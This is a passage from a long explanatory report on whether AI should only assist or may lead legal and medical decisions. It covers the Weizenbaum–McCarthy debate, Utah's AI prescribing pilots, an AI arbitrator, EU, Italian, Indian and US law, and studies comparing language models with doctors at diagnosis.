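# Whether AI Should Lead Legal or Medical Decisions Before It Has Human Qualities

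## The position and the argument for it

Judges and doctors use artificial intelligence (AI) to search records, summarise evidence and draft documents. Many of them, and several of the bodies that represent them, hold that AI should only assist in legal and medical decisions until it can reliably exercise human judgement. In a supporting role, AI informs or drafts, and a human professional makes each decision. In a leading role, AI's output takes effect unless a human steps in, or without any human review of the case. The dispute over which role AI should have began in the 1970s, long before any computer could seriously be considered for the leading one.

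For example, a judge may have to sentence a man of twenty-three who has pleaded guilty to burglary. The law sets a range, from a community sentence to several years in prison, and lists factors to weigh. She has to judge whether his apology is sincere, how much his childhood should count, what prison would do to his small daughter, and what he owes the woman whose house he broke into. She cannot calculate the sentence from the file. She has to choose it, tell him in person, and give reasons that a higher court can examine.

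Another example is a man of seventy with early prostate cancer. Surgery, radiotherapy and regular monitoring may give him similar odds of being alive in ten years, but quite different odds of incontinence and impotence. His doctor has to read the scan and the biopsy correctly, and another specialist can check her reading. She also has to find out what he minds most, when he may not know himself, or may be saying what he thinks his wife wants to hear. The choice is his, but patients rely heavily on a doctor's recommendation, so her view of what would be good for him strongly influences the decision.

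People who would keep AI in a supporting role for decisions like these rarely set out their reasoning in steps. Put in order, it runs:

1. Such decisions need certain human qualities.
2. Present AI lacks those qualities.
3. A decision-maker without them should only assist one who has them.
4. So AI should only assist, until it has them.

The word "until" implies slightly more than the premises support. If AI acquired the qualities, this objection would no longer apply, but someone would still have to show that AI ought to lead. The rule that AI should assist someone with the right qualities also depends on such a person being available, so it doesn't help a patient who can't reach a doctor.

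### Three senses of having a human quality

Four qualities come up repeatedly: practical judgement (seeing what a particular case calls for when the rules do not settle it), empathy, moral understanding and accountability. Whether an AI system could "embody" any of them depends on what the word means, so this report uses a working division into three senses. The people quoted below do not use this division, though most rely on one sense or another.

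In the *performance sense*, a system has a quality if it reliably decides as a person with that quality would. In the *experience sense*, it has the quality only if it feels or understands as a person does. In the *standing sense*, it has the quality only if people can blame it, it can answer for itself, and it is subject to the same treatment as they are.

The sentencing example shows that a system can have empathy in one of these senses and lack it in another. Suppose a system recognizes signs of remorse, gives the daughter's situation due weight, and consistently reaches the sentences an empathetic judge would pass. It has empathy in the performance sense. It may do all this while feeling nothing, with no idea what it is like to lose three years, in which case it lacks empathy in the experience sense. Even if it could feel, it would lack empathy in the standing sense, which the judge has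 because she could one day be tried under the same law and the defendant knows it. People can also have one kind of empathy without another. An exhausted oncologist can do everything a caring doctor would do without feeling anything, while her patient's brother cares deeply and gives terrible advice.

The argument works only if the qualities mean the same thing in every premise. A reader may agree that sentencing needs empathy while thinking of the sentences an empathetic judge would pass, then agree that AI lacks empathy while thinking of feelings. Both claims are plausible, but they don't support a conclusion together because they use "empathy" in different senses. Defenders of the argument have to choose one sense and keep to it. In the performance sense, experiments can test whether AI has the qualities, and the answer can change from one year to the next. In the experience sense, it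 is easier to believe that AI lacks them, though there is no agreed test, but harder to explain why a decision needs the feeling if it would be the same without it. In the standing sense, AI would need a change in law or custom to gain the qualities, and better engineering may not help at all.

This bears on a second distinction, between "not yet" and "never". The two views recommend the same rule today, so people often confuse them. But anyone who says "not yet" should explain what would change their mind, and anyone who says "never" should explain why no improvement could be enough. National Magazine's *Keeping humans in the loop* reported a 2019 talk in which the philosopher Pim Haselager separated a practical reason for human control from a principled one. His practical reason was that people still make some decisions most efficiently or reliably. His principled reason was that only people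 should perform certain acts, such as sentencing offenders. Only the principled reason would still apply if AI became better than people at these decisions.

### Weizenbaum, McCarthy and the first round

The dispute goes back to *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), by Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). A decade earlier, Weizenbaum had written ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations, most famously imitating a psychotherapist who turns the patient's own words into questions. According to Berry's *The Limits of Computation* (2023), the program scanned a sentence from left to right for ranked keywords and applied a rule attached to a keyword to turn the sentence into a reply. "Everybody" outranked "I", so a complaint about everybody could produce a question about whom in particular the user meant.

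People took to ELIZA anyway. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him build the program for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Some psychiatrists thought such a system could treat several hundred patients an hour. Weizenbaum was appalled and wrote *Computer Power and Human Reason* in response.

The book also answered a question from John McCarthy, who ran the AI laboratory at Stanford. McCarthy had asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and his own answer was nothing. Invention & Technology's *Joe and Eliza* quotes Weizenbaum calling the idea of a computer serving as a judge or a therapist "a monstrous obscenity".

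*Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024) reprints a passage in which Weizenbaum granted that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and may even reach correct ones, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". A few lines later he wrote that nobody yet knew how to make a computer wise, and that for this reason "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". The first objection is permanent, while the second applies only until someone learns how to make a computer wise, so the two are in tension.

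A letter from the same spring, *A Response to John McCarthy* (Weizenbaum, 1976), suggests which he meant. Weizenbaum repeated that he saw no way to put a bound on the intelligence a computer could in principle attain. But he argued that a computer gets its knowledge of the world through a different history from a human being's, so its intelligence must remain "alien" with respect to a certain range of human affairs. On this view, more computing power does not help. He also had an objection that did not depend on the computer's ability. A surgeon has to hold a patient at a psychological distance to cut, and Weizenbaum thought many surgeons end up seeing everyone as an object. He feared, without offering evidence, that a patient in the care of a machine would come to see himself that way.

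In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, the Stanford computer scientist Buchanan (1976) summarized the book's argument as follows. It is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons. Computers can never fully understand human problems, because they must ignore the parts of human experience that no language can describe. Therefore it is wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding of human problems and empathy for them. This is close to the four-step argument above, with "never" in place of "not yet".

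Buchanan doubted the moral premise about whole persons because we sometimes want anonymity, as in voting. A judge who disregards a defendant's wealth is also deliberately not looking at the whole person. Buchanan thought the danger came mostly from bad users. In his view, a competent user understands the basis for a program's decisions and remains able and willing to override them, which is an early version of the idea that AI should play a supporting role.

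McCarthy's review, "An Unreasonable Book", was hostile. He read Weizenbaum as claiming that computers could not reason as powerfully as people, which Weizenbaum denied having claimed, and he saw nothing wrong with machine psychotherapy if it cured patients. To counter Weizenbaum's point about the alienness of computers, McCarthy (1976) argued in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* that people who are deaf, mute and blind develop views of the world surprisingly like everyone else's. The example shows that understanding survives the loss of two senses, but it is weaker than it looks because these people still have bodies, families and a death to fear, which are what Weizenbaum had in mind.

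McCarthy nevertheless called work on a computer psychotherapist premature until researchers understood mental processes better. One of the questions he proposed for public debate was whether it is immoral to try to write a program that gives psychiatric treatment, assuming the precautions that medicine customarily takes in testing for efficacy and side effects. So he also favored waiting, and the test he had in mind was the one doctors apply to a drug.

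Two readers of Weizenbaum's book drew better arguments from it than he had made. The geneticist Lederberg (1976) thought most of the book's case was repeated assertion of personal faith, but he found one argument persuasive, that compassion and judgement draw on a knowledge of the world that comes only from a lifetime of being human, "of having shared love". This is the plainest version of the experience sense. Lederberg added that we should hold the people we trust for ethical leadership to the same standard, so a cold judge would fail it just as a machine would.

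In *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book*, Kuipers (1976), at MIT, called computer judges inappropriate on technical rather than moral grounds. He argued that an enormous cultural gulf would divide even an intelligent computer from the people it judged or treated, and that social scientists can say a good deal about how much common culture a judge or a psychiatrist needs. He also wrote that nobody could yet say what it would mean for a machine to take responsibility, and that until somebody could, a human must answer for anything a machine does. This is a "not yet" in the standing sense, and it depends on an advance in our ideas about responsibility, which no improvement in the machine would supply by itself.

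D'Amato (1977), a professor at Northwestern University, gave the lawyers' reply in *Can/Should Computers Replace Judges?*. He imagined that legal theory had succeeded completely, so that existing law settled every case. A computer would take the facts and return a number, positive if the plaintiff wins and negative if the defendant does, with its size showing how strongly the law favours the winner. He suggested that by replacing judges with this computer, we might lose only arbitrariness, discretion and bias, for which "human judgment" may be a polite name. For example, a judge might unconsciously favour deferential litigants, a bias nobody would want to preserve.

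D'Amato also accused Weizenbaum of ignoring cost. Most people who need a psychotherapist cannot afford one, so their alternative to the computer is no therapy. He admitted that this argument does not fully apply to courts, where the parties do not pay the judge, and his proposal was modest. Computers should start with procedure, jurisdiction and the question of which state's law applies, because litigants spend fortunes on these issues before any court reaches the merits. A higher court could review every case that scored between -0.05 and 0.05. He thought criminal cases would be the worst place to begin. He conceded that a computer without empathy might produce bizarre results on the substance of the law, and he wanted to keep a human supreme court as a safeguard.

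### What large language models change

D'Amato's computer depended on lawyers who would read old cases and type in the relevant facts. The systems now in question are mostly large language models (LLMs), AI systems that answer in ordinary language. Companies train them on a vast body of books, articles and web pages. At each step, the model predicts the next fragment of a word in a stretch of text. The training program compares the prediction with what actually came next and slightly adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to make the right answer more likely. Developers then train the model further on example answers, human ratings and problems with checkable solutions, so that it responds usefully to requests. The model writes its answer a fragment at a time, and each fragment depends on everything before it.

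Such a system learns what it can from what judges and everyone else have written, rather than being told what judges know in McCarthy's sense. His question therefore changes slightly, to what judges and doctors know that is never written down. Kuipers's cultural gulf looks narrower for a machine trained on this much human writing than it did for the machines of 1976. Lederberg's point still holds, because the machine has only read about human lives and has not lived one.

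In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) argues that AI systems that learn from text should never serve as judges. Even if such a system accurately predicted how a good human judge would decide a case, he says, the prediction would come from correlations among such things as patterns of syntax in legal texts. He concludes that an AI judge is undesirable in concept, not just beyond present technology. Like Weizenbaum, he objects that the machine's decisions would rest on unacceptable bases, but he grants that its predictions could be accurate.

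The law professor Eugene Volokh takes the opposite view. Axios' *Can judging be automated?* (2018) reported that he would accept a computer judge if a panel of humans thought its written opinions were at least as good as a human judge's. He said of the qualities of a good judge that "wise, merciful, compassionate, and judicious is as it does", which uses those words only in the performance sense. He and Ebrahimi Afrouzi disagree about whether the basis of a decision matters once the computer's decisions and written reasons match a good judge's. The concern that a system which matches good judges on familiar cases will go wrong on strange ones is about performance, and testing could in principle answer it, so Ebrahimi Afrouzi's objection cannot depend on it.

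### Who holds which view now

*AI Isn't Ready to Make Unsupervised Decisions*, published in Harvard Business Review in September 2022, was an early popular statement of "not yet". It appeared two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It argued that algorithms still largely lacked empathy, ethics and the ability to see the bigger picture, and that whether AI could acquire feelings and empathy remained to be seen. The article combines an objection about experience, that AI lacks feelings, with one about performance, that it misses the bigger picture and fails to give the reasoning behind a decision. The objection about performance has become outdated faster. An LLM will give reasons for anything on request, though they may not be what produced its answer.

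Medical professional bodies mostly describe the role AI should have without saying how long it should be limited to that role. The American Medical Association prefers the phrase "augmented intelligence", to stress that the technology assists doctors. The American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, said in 2024 that AI should complement physicians' decision-making and not replace it.

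John Roberts, the Chief Justice of the United States, devoted his 2023 year-end report on the federal courts to AI. He predicted that human judges would be around for a while, because a judge at sentencing weighs the sincerity of what the defendant says, and a shaking hand or a moment's hesitation can matter. Most people, he wrote, still trust humans more than machines to draw the right inference from such signs. His reasoning leaves open the possibility that AI could lead such decisions later, since machines could get better at reading these signs and people could come to trust them more.

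Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, rules out AI judges permanently. Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges* reports on his June 2026 article in *The Daily Telegraph*, in which he wrote that AI lacks "an ability to empathise with human beings" and that judging calls for moral and emotional response as well as logic. He added that people will not accept an adverse decision from a machine as readily as from a person. That claim cannot justify "never" by itself, because public attitudes change. His argument therefore rests mainly on his view that a judge's work can never be impersonal, whereas D'Amato had counted impersonality among the benefits.

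Two judges of India's Supreme Court took a similar position in 2026. LiveLaw's *AI Should Assist Judges, Not Replace Human Decision-Making* (2026) reports that Justice N. Kotiswar Singh, speaking in Brussels, saw significant potential for AI in the administration of the courts, but not as a replacement for human decision-making. In September, according to IANS's *AI can assist justice delivery, but cannot be decision-maker* (2026), Justice N. V. Anjaria said that AI can reveal patterns across hundreds of cases that people might miss, but cannot decide what should be done in an individual case. He attached no date or test to this limit, so he could have meant "not yet" or "never". At the same event, Sunita Agarwal, the chief justice of the Gujarat High Court, asked for clear rules that separate the tasks where courts may use AI from those that belong to human judgement alone.

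## What counts as a leading role and who may give AI one today

A rule that reserves some tasks for human judgement, of the kind Agarwal asked for, must distinguish assisting from deciding. The simplest test is what happens to the patient or litigant if the human professional does nothing. Suppose a woman of fifty-eight is about to run out of lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, and a tenant is suing for a $900 deposit that the landlord kept because of a stained carpet. AI could have any of five degrees of authority over either case.

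| Step | The prescription | The small claim |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | AI lists her doses, her other drugs and her last blood test. The doctor decides whether to renew. | AI puts the lease, photographs and messages in order. The judge decides who pays. |
| Recommending | AI proposes a 90-day renewal. The pharmacy gets nothing until the doctor approves it. | AI drafts a judgment for $650. It has no force until the judge signs it. |
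| Deciding subject to veto | The renewal goes to the pharmacy this evening unless the doctor stops it. | The judgment takes effect in fourteen days unless the judge withdraws it. |
| Deciding with later audit | The renewal goes out at once. A doctor checks it, or a sample of renewals like it, afterwards. | The tenant can collect at once. A judge later reads one judgment in ten. |
| Deciding alone | The renewal goes out and no doctor ever looks at it. | The judgment stands and no judge ever reads it. |

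Informing and recommending are supporting roles, and the other three are leading roles. Recommending differs from deciding subject to veto when the doctor is absent, even though the same doctor may be looking at the same screen in both cases. If the doctor is off sick, the woman runs out of pills when the AI can only recommend, but gets them when it decides subject to veto, whether or not she should have them.

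Auditing decisions afterwards protects some people better than others. If a doctor finds the next day that a prescription was wrongly renewed, she can phone the patient, who has probably taken only one tablet. A judge who finds a wrong judgment a month later may have to recover money from someone who has already spent it. If he reads only one judgment in ten, he will probably never see that one, so his audit mostly helps future tenants by exposing faults in the system. A right of appeal doesn't turn a leading role into a supporting one either, because the losing party has to suspect a mistake and have the energy to pursue it.

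AI's authority can also depend on which answer it gives. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from letting AI deny care as medically unnecessary. Only a licensed clinician may do that. The law leaves insurers freer to automate approvals, presumably because patients fear wrongful refusals from an insurer. With prescriptions, the greater worry is a wrongful approval, which can poison the patient.

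### When a signature hides a leading role

A doctor who approves two hundred AI-proposed prescription renewals in an hour is formally the one deciding, but in practice the AI is making the decisions unless she has the information, time and authority to reach a different answer. Her rate of agreement doesn't settle the matter, because 99% agreement could mean that she has stopped reading or that the system is nearly always right. Her employer could find out by planting some wrong recommendations and counting how many she catches.

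The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a version of this problem in case C-634/21, decided in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving unfavourable information from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score, it gave a general outline, withheld the details as a trade secret, and argued that only the lender had made a decision.

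The Court disagreed and held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led a bank to refuse a consumer loan. The judges also saw a gap in SCHUFA's reading. The lender could not explain the score because it did not know how SCHUFA had reached it, and SCHUFA would not have had to explain it because, by its own reading, it had made no decision.

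"Draws strongly" is a lower bar than relying on nothing else, so the score can count as the decision even when a human takes part. The ruling concerned a score that one company sells to another for use in contracts, so it does not directly cover a hospital's own software or a judge's risk tool, but its reasoning carries over easily. If patients who get a poor score from a triage system are almost always sent home, the nurse who signs the form is in much the same position as the lender.

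### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has gone further than any other American state in letting AI prescribe. The state's own documents are fairly clear that doctors check every case in the first phase of each pilot but don't have to in later phases, though reports conflict on this point.

Utah's legislature set up the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The Office can sign agreements that temporarily suspend or adjust a state rule for one company, if the agency that regulates the field also signs. Its first agreement on prescribing was with Doctronic, a New York start-up that runs an AI health assistant. The terms are in the Office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all the parties signed on 23 and 24 October 2025, despite its title. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) dated the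 launch to December, a month before the public heard of it.

Doctronic's system may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed professional has already prescribed the drug. It may not start a treatment or change a dose. The agreement's drug list has 192 entries. Many are mild, such as vitamin E and antihistamines, but the list also includes antidepressants, dementia drugs and the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. It excludes controlled substances.

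A patient asking for lisinopril would first prove her identity and photograph the bottle or its label. The system would match the name, read the dose, and check Surescripts, an electronic prescription network, in case a doctor had since changed the prescription. Then it would ask what she takes the drug for, whether it is working, what side effects she has noticed, what else she takes, and whether she has had the recommended blood tests. If her answers fit the clinical guidelines, it would approve the renewal. If they were complicated, contradictory or worrying, it would pass her to a physician. She could also ask for a physician at any point.

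The agreement set out three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician would review each renewal before it reached the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, each renewal would go straight to the pharmacy and a physician would review it afterwards. From then on, physicians would review 5–10% of renewals each month. So Doctronic's AI starts by recommending renewals and is then meant to decide them, with physicians auditing afterwards. Pharmacists have something close to a veto throughout, because Doctronic must tell them which renewals came from AI and they can refer any of these to a Doctronic physician. But a pharmacist has little reason to stop a routine renewal of a familiar drug, and has not heard the patient's answers.

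The state has since made the first phase harder to leave. According to the Office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Doctronic must now complete 250 prescriptions within a group of drugs and get the Office's approval before that group can advance. Under the original terms, 250 blood-pressure renewals could have allowed antidepressants to advance. The Office also removed butalbital, a barbiturate used in headache pills, and flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, from the list of drugs.

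Every one of these prescriptions has a physician's name on it, even those no physician has seen. According to the Office, a physician approves each refill "either directly or through the protocol" that physicians set for the AI. But the agreement protects professionals from state discipline if they rely on the AI "solely by being the named prescriber" and have no direct contact with the patient. A pharmacist or patient can't tell from the name on the label whether the physician considered the case.

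Of the three senses of judgement, Utah requires the AI to meet the performance sense by showing that it decides as physicians would. A human gives it standing, because that person holds a licence the state can act against and can be held responsible.

#### What has happened so far

About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported that the pilot was still in its first phase, with a licensed practitioner authorising every request. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic rated none of the disagreements between its system and the clinicians above "minor-to-moderate risk". An outside team that tested the system by attacking it found possible weaknesses, which the Office thought unlikely to harm ordinary users. The Office had no robust evidence yet that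 patients benefited.

Results for the first five months followed in May. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The sample was small, and the physicians worked for Doctronic, so the Office began an independent review. Still, the physicians rejected roughly one recommendation in eleven, which is decent evidence that they were reading them. In the later phases, some renewals that a physician would have held back would therefore reach the pharmacy, though a disagreement isn't always a danger to the patient.

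In a letter dated 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) strongly recommended that the state suspend the Doctronic pilot, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the state's reply the next day, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). The state continued the pilot. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) addressed one obvious weakness of the pilot by considering whether Doctronic should have to see the health record held by a patient's regular doctor. It partly compared the AI with ordinary practice, where clinicians also renew prescriptions on incomplete information. The board now has a working group on AI that meets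 the Office regularly and comments on new proposals.

In July, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that doctors were still reviewing all of Doctronic's refills and that the company expected to move to full automation soon. It also reported that the five people overseeing the programme were AI specialists and that none was a doctor. The agreement's first term ended in October 2026. The Office can extend it, but this isn't automatic.

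Utah has also approved Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric medication. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, the system may not handle benzodiazepines or antipsychotics, and must hand the patient to a clinician immediately if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania or a pregnancy.

#### From renewing a drug to choosing one

The pilot that Nolla Health announced in October 2026 gives AI a larger task. Its system assesses a patient's acne from photographs of the face and structured questions, then chooses a treatment. No doctor has diagnosed the patient beforehand, whereas Doctronic's AI always starts from a doctor's earlier decision.

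The state has kept the medical risk low. Nolla's AI can prescribe only creams and gels, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid, and must choose from pre-approved treatment plans. It must turn away or refer anyone under 18, anyone pregnant or breastfeeding, and anyone with severe acne. It cannot prescribe isotretinoin, the powerful acne drug once sold as Accutane, or any other pill.

Two published accounts of the review stages differ on numbers and intervals, but in both the AI eventually issues prescriptions before a physician reviews them. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a physician approving each prescription for the first 100 patients, then reviewing prescriptions daily after the fact for 500 patients, then reviewing a sample weekly. In the Office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, two independent physicians must approve every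 prescription in the first stage. To advance, the system must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and miss none of the warning signs that should stop it. Physicians then review prescriptions weekly after the fact, and in the final stage they audit at least 10% each month.

The Office has contributed to the confusion. Asked whether AI is prescribing without human oversight, it answers that "No AI pilot launches without direct human oversight", which is true of the launch. Elsewhere on the same page, it says a clinician reviews diagnostic work "before it changes anyone's care", which contradicts its own description of the later stages. Anyone who read only those two sentences would think that AI in Utah will always have a supporting role.

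Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in real cases. That would narrowly pass the 95% test, while Doctronic's 91% would not. Doctronic's original agreement includes agreement with physicians as a benchmark but sets no passing mark. After a severe adverse event, Nolla must tell the state within 24 hours and return to full physician review. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

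Two more approved pilots had not begun by early October. August AI will renew prescriptions, and Expect Fitness will design pelvic-floor exercise plans. Vaidya (2026) noted in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* that all three new pilots could eventually run without human review.

Utah is the clearest case of a government treating limits on AI's role as temporary. The Office rules out emergency care and unstable patients for now but says "Nothing is excluded forever". It demands more evidence as the possible harm grows. Its critics on the licensing board could accept that principle and still think the state has moved too soon.

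### An AI arbitrator for construction disputes

Law's closest parallel to the later phases in Utah, though not an exact one, is the AI arbitrator introduced in November 2025 by the American Arbitration Association, a large private provider of dispute resolution. It began with two-party construction disputes in which both sides agree to use it and to have their case decided on documents, without a hearing. Nobody has to judge a witness's face or voice in these cases, so Roberts's point about the shaking hand doesn't apply.

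The "AI arbitrator" reads each side's submissions and summarises the claims, and the parties can check that it has understood them. It then analyses the evidence and drafts an award with reasons. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it where necessary and issues it. The award binds the parties because the human issued it, so despite its name, the AI only recommends a decision.

The association promoted the service by forecasting lower costs and faster awards. Those savings would not show whether the arbitrator or the AI is deciding, because an arbitrator can also save time by reading less. A better measure would be how often the arbitrator changes who wins or how much they get. If that almost never happened, the question from the SCHUFA case would arise here too. One difference is that both parties chose this procedure, whereas a tenant whom a court assigned to such a system would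 not have chosen it.

### What the law allows

The main rules differ in how strictly they keep AI out of the leading role, and several are less strict than they appear from their best-known sentences.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024, for example, says in recital 61 that AI may support judges but should not replace them, and that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". It gives no date or level of ability at which this would change, so the limit reads as permanent. But a recital only helps courts interpret a law and imposes no duty by itself. The binding text, in Annex III, lists as "high-risk" AI that helps judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts. Similar uses in alternative dispute resolution are also listed, so a European version of the AI arbitrator would probably be high-risk too.

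High-risk systems are legal if they meet certain conditions, including human oversight under Article 14. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, override it and stop it, and the oversight must suit the system's risks and degree of autonomy. Article 14 doesn't clearly require a person to approve each case. The binding rules therefore bar AI only when it lacks safeguards, while recital 61 would bar AI judges permanently. The Act also treats many AI medical devices as high-risk, but it has no equivalent recital for doctors. The high-risk duties were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. In 2026 the EU's legislators agreed to postpone that date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

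Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the provision at issue in the SCHUFA case, has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such a decision is allowed if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it with suitable protections, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result. Decisions that use health data face a stricter test and generally need explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Article 22 therefore also allows AI to decide if the safeguards are in place. European data-protection regulators say in their guidelines that token human involvement doesn't exempt a decision from the article,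 and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the outcome.

Italy is stricter. Article 15 of its Law 132/2025, in force since October 2025, always reserves to the judge every decision on the interpretation and application of the law, on the facts and evidence, and on the ruling itself. Article 7 lets AI support prevention, diagnosis and treatment but always leaves the decision to medical professionals. Neither article has an expiry date or a test that AI could pass, so the restrictions are permanent unless parliament changes them. On its face, the law would allow the first phase of either Utah pilot but forbid the second. Like most such laws, it doesn't specify how much thought the professional must give a decision before agreeing with the AI.

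In India, individual High Courts have made the rules so far, each for the courts it supervises. The Kerala High Court's policy of July 2025 forbids district court judges from using AI to reach findings, grant relief or write judgments. The Gujarat High Court adopted a policy in 2026 that also bars AI from judicial decisions and reasoning. Both bans are unconditional, and neither has a set end point. But a High Court can revise its own policy without parliament, so these bans are easier to undo than Italy's.

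The United States has no general federal rule on whether AI may make medical decisions. States license doctors, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. Federal law exempts some decision-support software from device regulation. Among other conditions, the software must advise a health professional who can independently review the basis for its recommendations and does not have to rely primarily on them. In January 2026 guidance, the FDA relaxed its reading of that exemption and no longer intends to enforce device requirements merely because software offers a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

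Software outside the exemption may need FDA authorisation. In 2018 the agency authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a result that no clinician has to interpret. The FDA therefore bars AI from a leading role only when the AI lacks the required authorisation.

Utah can waive only its own rules, so its agreements don't settle whether the system complies with federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asked in ASCO AI in Oncology whether Nolla's system is a medical device, whether it needed FDA review before the pilot began, and whether federal law lets anyone but a licensed human prescribe the drugs. The exemption for software that advises professionals seems unlikely to cover the system, because it deals directly with patients.

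H.R. 238, which Representative David Schweikert introduced in January 2025, would settle Gerke's last question. It would let AI count as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs if a state statute authorises it to do so and the FDA has approved, cleared or authorised the technology. Congress has not passed the bill. Even if it did, Utah's current pilots might not qualify, because they depend on temporary agreements with an agency and no Utah statute names AI as a prescriber.

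## Judgement in medicine: how AI compares with doctors

Researchers have tested the claim that present AI lacks human qualities more thoroughly in medicine than in any other field, but their experiments test only judgement in the performance sense.

Judgement in this sense involves several skills, and a doctor or an AI system can be good at some and poor at others. Suppose a man of sixty arrives at an emergency department short of breath. The doctor has to draw out his history, including the long flight he doesn't think worth mentioning. She has to weigh a blood clot in the lung against pneumonia and heart failure, and choose tests, since a scan would find a clot but expose him to radiation. If it is a clot, he and the doctor have to choose a treatment, and blood thinners are riskier if he often falls. Throughout, she has to notice anything that doesn't fit, such as a rash that none of the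 three diagnoses would explain.

### Formulas and the broken leg

Psychologists were comparing experts with mechanical rules decades before language models existed. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl of the University of Minnesota reviewed about twenty studies that compared trained clinicians with simple statistical formulas at predicting such things as whether a student would fail or a parolee would reoffend. In nearly every study the formula did at least as well. Grove and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, pooled 136 studies from medicine and psychology and found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the formula was clearly better in 33–47% of the studies and the clinician in 6–16%. Clinicians did relatively worse when they had interview material, which counts against the view that meeting the person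 gives human judgement its edge.

Meehl also described the best case for overriding a formula. Suppose an equation gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then we learn that he has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would override the equation, which doesn't account for broken legs. But Meehl didn't think this justified clinicians in overriding formulas generally. People who are free to override a formula tend to find too many exceptions, and if they are wrong more often than right, their predictions get worse.

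In these studies, people had already decided which facts mattered and collected them. A formula cannot ask about the flight or order the scan. An LLM can attempt both, and can also consider a broken leg if somebody has recorded it. So Meehl's exception now applies mainly to facts that are missing from the record or that the model overlooks.

### Weighing possible diagnoses

The most informative recent comparison used real patients' records. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) compared o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in December 2024, with two senior doctors. The records came from 76 randomly selected emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a teaching hospital in Boston. The model and the doctors listed likely diagnoses at three points: on the patient's arrival, after an emergency doctor's assessment,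 and on admission to a ward or intensive care. Two other doctors scored the lists blind and could rarely tell which were the model's.

When the patients arrived, o1 gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one for 51 of the 76 (67.1%), compared with 42 (55.3%) and 38 (50.0%) for the two doctors. By admission, when more information was available, o1's lead over the better doctor had shrunk to two patients, 62 against 60. Its lead was probably larger on arrival because recalling many possible diseases matters most when information is scarce.

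Two doctors are a small sample, and the scorers gave matching marks to only 54% of the lists. The comparison also used only text, so the doctors could not see the patient. Adam Rodman, one of the study's senior authors, told Narang (2026), in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, that he looks at patients when he examines them and can "hear the hesitation in their voices". John Roberts made the same point about judges at sentencing. Rodman thinks LLMs are good with information that a doctor has already gathered but bad at gathering it, for example by examining the patient or ringing other people.

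The other five experiments in the paper used written cases. The largest used 143 diagnostic puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. An early version of o1 included the right diagnosis in its list of possibilities for 78.3% of them and put it first for 52%. It did slightly worse on puzzles published after its training data ended, but the difference could be due to chance, so memorised answers probably don't explain much of the result.

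The paper's abstract slightly overstates the results in saying that the model outperformed doctors in all the experiments. On diagnoses too dangerous to miss, the model had no statistically significant advantage. On six never-published cases, it scored 97% against 74% for doctors using ordinary reference sources, but with so few cases that gap could also be chance. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues titled an earlier version *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), but dropped the word "superhuman" before the paper was published in *Science*.

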